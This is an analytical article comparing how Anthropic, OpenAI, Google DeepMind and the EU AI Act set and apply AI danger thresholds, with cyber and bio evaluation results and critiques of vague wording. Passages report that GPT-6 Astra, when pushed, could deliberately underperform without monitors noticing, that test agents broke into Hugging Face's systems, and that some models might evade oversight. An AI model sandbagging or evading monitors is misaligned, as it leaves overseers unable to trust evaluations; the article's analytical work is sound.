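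Anthropic also asked experts to work out attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on the scale, while a third gave it 0. Three points is a large gap on a five-point scale, but each expert worked on a separate scenario, so this was not a clean test of agreement. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic also cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice.

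Even so, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the wider biological safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5. These safeguards restrict some legitimate research. As with Opus 4.6, Anthropic added protections without classifying the model as above the threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks what result would have put it above. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether an estimate of 30 days would change the determination. Readers can see how far a case is from HIIK's threshold of 60 deaths, even if that threshold is arbitrary.

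### Rigid lists and movable thresholds

Critics object that a company under commercial pressure can use flexible rules to reach the answer it wants. In a forum discussion of the October 2024 revision, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter pointed out that the chief executive has a huge incentive to release models, because holding them back could endanger the company. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive only approves or rejects a written case that a model is below the threshold. The reply fairly corrects the description of the procedure, but it does not remove the chief executive's incentive to release models.

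The timing of the changes strengthens the critics' argument. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by some insiders in the same month it first applied the standard. It retired the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to rule out. It tightened the conditions for a research speed-up one week before it assessed its July models. This doesn't prove a motive, because real cases often expose badly written rules. But without fixed thresholds like UCDP's, readers of Anthropic's determinations often can't tell whether the models or the rules have changed.

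Mowshowitz calls the assessments "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by its impression. He adds that this usually leads to good decisions.

Anthropic argues in its defence that fixed lists were "overly rigid". Tests chosen in advance may miss a new danger or raise a false alarm, and the company's best tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic's first policy also set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but the company later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. A company that could never revise its thresholds would have to spend money on safeguards against the wrong danger.

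Anthropic also argues that some of the protections it once envisaged for later levels may be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. If Anthropic paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

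The argument about rigidity is convincing for tests and lists of safeguards, which go out of date, but less convincing as a reason to redefine a threshold when models are close to it. The argument about competitors would justify a weaker promise even if Anthropic could place every model perfectly, so it needs to be judged as a claim about competition rather than measurement.

Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough. But under version 3.4, outside review is required only if Anthropic first concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic decides that a model is below the threshold, no outsider has to check that decision. METR reviewed the August report anyway, and since April Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review.

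## OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic has judged all its recent models to be below its research threshold, but in September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra above the highest cybersecurity threshold in its own framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The threshold's wording leaves a lot of room for judgement, but a British government institute also tested the model and reported in December that the results supported the rating.

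### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework now has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In the 2025 edition, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

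OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions for Critical, and a model has to meet only one of them:

1. It can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and write working programs to exploit them, "without human intervention".
2. It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on "hardened targets", given only a general goal.

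A hardened system is one that its makers or owners have strengthened against attack. Neither condition contains a number, and careful evaluators could disagree about what several of the words mean.

| Wording | A reading that is easier to meet | A reading that is harder to meet |
|---|---|---|
| "many" | several products | most of the systems a country relies on |
| "hardened" | current software with its usual protections on | a network that security staff also watch |
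| "critical systems" | a widely used browser | the controls of a power grid |
| "without human intervention" | nobody gives technical help | nobody gives any instruction after the first |

The word "hardened" matters most, because one difference between High and Critical is "reasonably hardened" versus "hardened". HIIK has the same problem with "serious" and "extensive" violence, but it adds a points system to separate them, while OpenAI relies on its experts' judgement.

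OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also paraphrases the first condition loosely, describing the model as able to find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed help with one step in ten would fit that description, but it would not be working without human intervention.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

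The rating was precautionary, like Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4. It had immediate effects because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI isolated its testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

OpenAI had recently learned that the tests themselves could be dangerous, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Conflict researchers don't have this problem, because they count deaths that have already happened.

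On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI determined that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if OpenAI judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so the rating's practical effect depends on a second judgement by the same company.

OpenAI based that second judgement partly on tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests in one set, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one in 12, so OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and monitors the model for unauthorised actions. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

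These restrictions have a drawback even if the rating is right. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that they would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses.

### A perfect score on known flaws

Astra's most striking result was a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and must write a working exploit for it. Astra got the same score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

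OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score, meaning that the model may have seen the test material in training. The score doesn't show whether the model worked out an attack or remembered it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one.

Even without contamination, no score on the test would show that Astra met the first condition for Critical, because the test has two validity problems. The condition concerns unknown flaws, but the test uses known ones. The test also runs only the JavaScript component, not a complete browser.

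A perfect score is also compatible with many failed attempts, because Astra had five attempts at each flaw and needed only one complete success for full marks. If a model succeeds in 56 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five about 98 percent of the time. That gives it an even chance of a perfect score on all 41 flaws.

Once a model scores 100 percent, the test can't measure how much more the model could do or whether its successor is better. HIIK's indicator for deaths also has a ceiling, since a region-month with 61 deaths and one with 6,000 both score 2 points. OpenAI has retired two tests it used to assess models for the High threshold, because recent models had reached the tests' ceilings.

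Low scores may be getting harder to interpret too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has not reported that Astra did this without being told to. This ability doesn't affect the cybersecurity rating, because nobody disputes that the model is highly capable. It matters more for biology, where OpenAI ran four new or retained tests for the Critical level and Astra fell short of the indicative mark on each. If later models can hide their abilities, a score below the mark will be weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold.

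### Newer flaws and expert assessments

To reduce the risk of contamination, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra wrote working exploits for them at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less computation. With only 20 flaws, each one accounts for five percentage points of the share solved, but a large gap between two models is still informative.

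The flaws in this version were recent but already known. Better evidence for the first condition came by accident, when Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI's experts then tested for that ability directly. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system's core, and asked it to find new flaws and break in. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

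Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that they had given it a version of the browser without some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra's attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

These results fit the first condition much better than the benchmark scores do, because the products were real and the flaws were new. But a browser and an operating system are only two targets, and the condition requires "many". A strict evaluator might also count the second request about the browser as human intervention. That seems too strict, since the experts changed the target without helping Astra attack it, but the wording allows it.

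### An outside evaluator and the word "hardened"

OpenAI also had Astra evaluated before release by Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be.

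| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The groups are meant to form an ordinal scale, but the results don't follow its order. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A challenge's difficulty for people may be a poor guide to its difficulty for models, or the groups may contain different kinds of task.

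There were also only seven elite challenges, so Astra's failure to solve any of them is weak evidence that it can't solve such challenges. A model with a 35 percent chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 5 percent of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05).

Irregular also observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". If "hardened" in OpenAI's threshold means "fully hardened", this counts against the Critical rating. If it means a current product with its normal protections, the rating has support, because OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat two such products. The two evaluators may agree about what the model did and disagree only about what counts as hardened.

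On the evidence available in September, Astra was clearly far more capable than the models rated High, but whether it was Critical depended on interpretation. OpenAI published Irregular's less favourable finding in its system card, so readers could see why the rating was difficult. OpenAI chose the higher level, which makes sense because the lower one would have meant weaker safeguards on a model that had just broken into a browser by itself.

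### The British test

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of a further check in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tested both models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research sections. A security firm helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no further guidance.

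| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. The test is relevant mainly to the second condition, because the models were given only a general goal and had to find their own way into the network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

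One of AISI's reasons for caution was that it had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the models. This doesn't count against the rating, because the threshold concerns what the model is capable of, and safeguards would only hide that capability.

The lack of active defenders is more serious. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. A run of 15 or 42 hours would give a real team time to notice something. If a target counts as hardened only when someone is defending it, AISI did not test the second condition. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include active defenders, partly because models may soon solve all the test networks that have none.

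A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This weakens the claim that they carried out a complete attack, since they could skip the first stage AISI had intended. AISI could settle the point by correcting the error and rerunning the test.

The network was also easier to attack than some real ones because AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons and had not installed the latest security updates. It was small and had no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on. But AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

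None of these limits explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the same lenient conditions. The test is therefore strong evidence that the two Astra models should be rated above Sol, which is rated High, but weaker evidence that they meet OpenAI's exact threshold for Critical.

Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra models that AISI tried on it solved it every time. The success rate can't rise any further, but time and cost can still distinguish models. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time, an improvement that an evaluator would miss by reporting only whether a model succeeded.

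AISI's support also doesn't measure intercoder agreement, because AISI already knew OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published it more than two months before the November tests. In a cleaner comparison, AISI would receive the evidence and the threshold's wording, and record its own rating before OpenAI disclosed one.

### The February complaint

The High threshold had also caused a dispute, seven months before Astra's release. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that this classification was precautionary too, because OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

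To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sent suspicious ones to a less capable model (OpenAI, *Cyber Safety*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that safeguards against the model itself misbehaving were missing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework also calls for these safeguards, which would protect against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, for example.

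The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said they were needed only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so under its reading the framework did not require the extra safeguards.

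OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified its intention in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI published that report with the model, so the clarification can't show how the company would have read the rule before it had a case to decide. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the original wording ambiguous.

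The complaint also raised the question of whether the model had long-range autonomy, which would make the safeguards mandatory even under OpenAI's reading. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked it, since an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

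OpenAI therefore applied two standards of proof to GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but assumed the model lacked autonomy even though no definitive test had shown this. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied under either reading of the rule.

The wording mattered legally because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers that break the law can be fined, potentially millions of dollars.

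OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's Office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the complaint had produced no public ruling when Nolan reported on it on 10 February. The dispute could have been the law's first test.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that SB 53 requires very little, because a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending its framework before the release. But a law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less or write vaguely, since a vague rule is harder to break. The EU has instead put a numerical threshold in the law itself, where developers can't reword it.

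## Google DeepMind's early-warning levels and the EU's computing threshold

The EU's threshold is an amount of computation, which a developer can estimate before testing what the model can do. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by capability, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but it also sets warning levels below them to help it notice when a model is getting close.

### The safety buffer

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause it. The framework has levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional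 expected harm at severe scale". Like OpenAI's Critical threshold, this wording contains no number.

A company that tests its models only occasionally could discover that one passed a critical level months ago. Google DeepMind (2024) planned from the start to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reaches a critical level. The company calls the warning mark an alert threshold. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a short safety summary for that model, explains that if a model is below this threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

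Suppose a critical level is at 100 points on some measure of ability, models improve by at most 5 points a month, and the company tests every four months. The alert threshold should then be 80. If today's model scores 79, its successors can reach at most 99 by the next test. If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, they could reach 111 before anyone tests them. The company would then have to lower the alert threshold to 68 or test every two and a half months, and the framework provides for both. Real alert thresholds are less exact, since they can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores.

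This buffer allows for progress between tests, but the tests can also be wrong. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) suggests that the company handles that doubt separately. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it records that it cannot rule this out and adds safeguards to match. Anthropic used the same precautionary classification for Claude Opus 4.

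When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, usually consisting of safeguards, with outside experts "as needed". An alert starts this extra work even if the model's level stays the same, whereas a conflict in HIIK's band between its upgrade and downgrade totals just keeps its level. If staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. That is sensible if the alert was set too low, though it also lets a company change a threshold that its own model has just reached.

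A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptably low) and approval from an internal body before release. Google DeepMind allows that body to consider what other companies have released. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds less risk. Two models at the same level can therefore have different safeguards.

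### Eleven challenges out of twelve

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. To decide what would count as dangerous help, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. One or two experts per attack estimated what each stage had cost, and the company estimated how much of each stage AI could take over. For example, if reconnaissance makes up 30 percent of an attack's cost and AI can do half of it, the attack becomes 15 percent cheaper. The critical level doesn't specify how much cheaper attacks must become.

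The company then ran two sets of challenges.

| Challenges | Solved by Gemini 2.5 models | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hard tasks that each test a single skill | 6 | 11 |
| 13 simulations of a whole attack | not given | 0 |

A typical task in the first set is to write an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the tasks, two of them through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them. The total of 11 put the model above the alert threshold.

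Each task in the second set required the model to complete several stages in a row, such as scouting a network, exploiting one flaw, mapping what lay behind it and exploiting another. The model finished none of the 13 tasks. Based on these preliminary results, the experts judged the model to be below the critical level. The company kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

The score of zero is a fairly convincing measure of what the model could do alone, because the testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. But 13 challenges is a small sample, and a model able to solve one in five challenges of this kind would still fail all 13 about 5 percent of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.05).

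A bigger problem is that the critical level concerns help to human attackers, who can link the stages themselves. A model that can perform almost every individual skill but can't combine them might still save a criminal a lot of money. The cost estimates are meant to measure these savings, so the determination depends on them and on how experts interpret them at least as much as on the zero result.

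Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the same alert, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so again in February 2026. Once a model passes the alert threshold, the buffer no longer ensures that its successors will be below the critical level, so the company has to test each new model against that level directly. Google DeepMind found Gemini 3.1 Pro better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. Its longer-reasoning mode did considerably worse once the testers allowed for running costs, which matters if the danger lies in making attacks cheaper.

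### A stronger model below the alert

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, reached the alert threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions and about the same on virology troubleshooting, yet the company placed it below the alert threshold.

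Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the revision sharpened the definitions of critical capability levels to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. The company also began to judge how much harm a model would add in the real world, whereas it had previously judged mainly the model's abilities in isolation.

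That is a better question, because high scores on biology questions don't show that a model can help someone make a weapon. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that, outside the nuclear domain, it mostly saved time in gathering public information. But anyone comparing alerts across models will see one disappear even as the models improve. As with HIIK's 2011 revision, readers can mistake a change in the rules for a change in what is being rated. The company kept its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro, so the missing alert had little practical effect.

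### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, which Flynn and colleagues describe as a way to spot "less extreme risks sooner". Both this level and an alert threshold are below a critical level, so they are easy to confuse.

| Mark | What it indicates | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment | closer analysis and a response plan |
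| Tracked Capability Level | a risk of significant but not severe harm | an assessment and safeguards in proportion |
| Critical Capability Level | a heightened risk of severe harm | stronger safeguards and a safety case |

An alert is a forecast, whereas a model at a tracked level is already dangerous enough to need attention. Before April, a model that could help with a smaller chemical attack but not a catastrophic one fell below every level in the framework.

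Google DeepMind has two tracked levels so far. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differs from the critical level mainly in using the word "significant" instead of "severe" to describe the harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier safeguards but objects that the framework never explains the difference between the two words. Two assessors could agree that a model would help someone kill 200 people and still put the model at different levels.

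The other tracked level concerns models that might escape human control. A model reaches it if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. This definition includes models the company is unsure about. The reviewer calls the wording "notably vague" and points out that readers can't tell which tests would show that a model has reached the level.

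Until April, almost the same wording defined a critical level in a part of the framework that Google DeepMind called exploratory. The company had no explicit rules for accepting the risk at that level, but it has them for the new one. The threshold now ranks lower but has firmer consequences. The framework no longer includes a second exploratory level, which covered models that could undermine control even while people monitored their outputs.

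### Gemini 4 and the pace of AI research

Google DeepMind has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Google DeepMind used to rely on a benchmark of research tasks for these levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on it, where 1 is a human expert's solution, and was still below the alert threshold. The benchmark was becoming less useful because a model can beat experts at tasks that take a few hours without speeding up a whole laboratory. The company now also uses evidence about its own progress. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so if a model could speed up that research,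 Google would notice first.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which places Argon below the first level. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

However, "substantially" in that level's definition can be interpreted in many ways. METR could dispute Anthropic's determination because Anthropic had specified a factor of two, but outsiders cannot make the equivalent calculation for Google.

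### Judgement inside the company

The GovAI reviewer's main criticism is that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google DeepMind does not specify when it will consult outside experts, what they will see, who can block a release or what happens if its teams disagree. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

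Outside groups tested Gemini 3 Pro using their own methods, and their findings informed the determinations. On cyberattacks, they found that the model was faster than people at some tasks but struggled with hard ones. However, Google DeepMind chose the groups, and its staff decided that the findings were consistent with the company's results. An alert threshold doesn't make these judgments more independent, because the same people decide whether a model has reached the alert and whether it has reached the critical level.

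### Ten trillion trillion operations

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication).

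The definition is relative, like ACLED's rankings, but the computing threshold is fixed. As the best models improve, a model just above the threshold falls further behind them, and the presumption becomes less accurate. The Act therefore allows the European Commission to change the threshold without a new law. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have delayed other duties under the Act but would not have changed the threshold.

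Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, so a company may have to report a model before it has been trained.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show that a large model does far worse than the leading ones on a wide range of tests. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof, as Anthropic did under its October 2024 policy.

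The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, its training data and computation, its test results, its autonomy and how many people use it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The EU court ruled that a casualty ratio alone could not defeat an asylum claim, and the Act's computing threshold is not decisive either. The Commission can exclude a model above the threshold from the systemic-risk class or add one below it. Outsiders may find it hard to follow disputes over classification, because the Commission must publish a list of the models in the class but need not publish the arguments. No provider had publicly contested a classification by the end of 2025, and under the Act's original timetable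 the Commission could not fine these providers until 2 August 2026.

### A model near the line

A common formula estimates the computation needed to train a language model:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

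Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is 10 percent below the threshold.

| | Operations | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 9.0 × 10^24 | no |
| True figure 20% lower | 7.2 × 10^24 | no |
| True figure 20% higher | 1.08 × 10^25 | yes |

A developer could easily make an error of that size, because the formula covers only the main training run, while the Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. If the developer spent 1.2 × 10^24 operations on artificial data and forgot to include them, the true total would be 1.02 × 10^25 and the model would exceed the threshold.

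The Commission's guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25. Even a count of operations has boundary cases, because any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be on the wrong side of the threshold without breaking the guidelines.

The choice of what to count can affect an estimate of training compute far more than errors in the count. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that its model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for any one token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct figure for the formula is 37 billion, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Using 671 billion by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, six times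 the threshold.

### Modified models

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation. If the original took 2 × 10^25 operations, a company that adds 5 × 10^24 is below that limit, and one that adds 7 × 10^24 is above it and takes on duties of its own. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for changing a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25.

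This spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for large developers. But a modification that uses little computation can make a model much more dangerous. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests, for example, takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to build it. Testing the model's capabilities and safeguards could detect that change, which would barely add to the count of operations.

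### Counting operations or testing abilities

DeepSeek-V3 also shows why computation is a weak proxy for danger. Its developer reported results comparable to those of leading closed models, using a third of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption. As training methods improve, more models will be able to reach that level with as little computation. Computation also doesn't measure what kind of ability a model has. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful to someone building a weapon than a much larger one trained to translate novels.

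A model can also gain ability after training if it spends longer on each answer, and the threshold doesn't count that computation. But the gain varies, and Google DeepMind found no sign that longer reasoning made Gemini 3.1 Pro more capable of cyberattacks.

The count still has advantages. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, whereas an evaluator needs a model to test. The total doesn't depend on how skilfully anyone questions the model, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming. Engineers working from the same training records should get similar totals, but cybersecurity experts reading the same transcripts might disagree about whether Gemini 3 Pro gave attackers enough help to cause severe harm. The count is easier for the Commission to check than a capability judgement only if the provider keeps proper records and hands them over.

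The errors also have different consequences. If a harmless model is above the EU's threshold, the provider has to test it or argue that it should be exempt. If a dangerous model is below the threshold, nothing happens unless the Commission notices and designates it. A wrong capability determination is worse in one respect, because it comes after testing and there may be no further check before release.

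In practice, each approach uses part of the other's method. Google DeepMind looks at a new version's size, origins and general test scores to decide whether it needs a full assessment, which takes more work. The EU similarly uses computation to decide which providers must evaluate their models for systemic risk. Judging whether such a model is actually dangerous then requires capability tests, with the same difficulties that Google DeepMind had in placing Gemini 3 Pro.

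## What carries over from conflict scales to AI levels

The choice between a simple count and a broader judgement also divides conflict researchers, with UCDP on one side and HIIK on the other.

| | What it measures | Who classifies | Form of the threshold | How doubt appears | Who can object | What follows from a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIIK | means and consequences of violence | mostly student volunteers | points from five indicators | not in the published level | anyone, informally | nothing automatic |
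| UCDP | deaths in a year | employed coders | 25 and 1,000 deaths | three estimates; a list of unclear cases | anyone, informally | nothing automatic |
| ACLED's index | four indicators of violence | ACLED staff | place in a ranking | not in the published level | anyone, informally | nothing automatic |
| Anthropic | what a model could help people do; pace of AI research | the company | words, plus a factor of two for research | precautionary classification | staff, outside reviewers, critics | safeguards and reports |
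| OpenAI | what a model can do | the company | words | "cannot rule out" announcements | watchdogs and other critics | safeguards, for Critical models even during development |
| Google DeepMind | harm a model could add; pace of AI research | the company | words, with alerts set lower | "cannot rule out" findings | critics, informally | safeguards and a safety case |
| EU AI Act | training computation, then capability | the European Commission, after the provider's notice | 10^25 operations | 30 percent tolerance for estimates | the provider | testing, reporting and security duties |

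The last column covers only what each system itself attaches to a level. Other organizations can attach more, as the World Bank did with death counts from UCDP and ACLED.

AI capability levels are as hard to compare across companies as wars are across HIIK and UCDP. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add, so a model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold.

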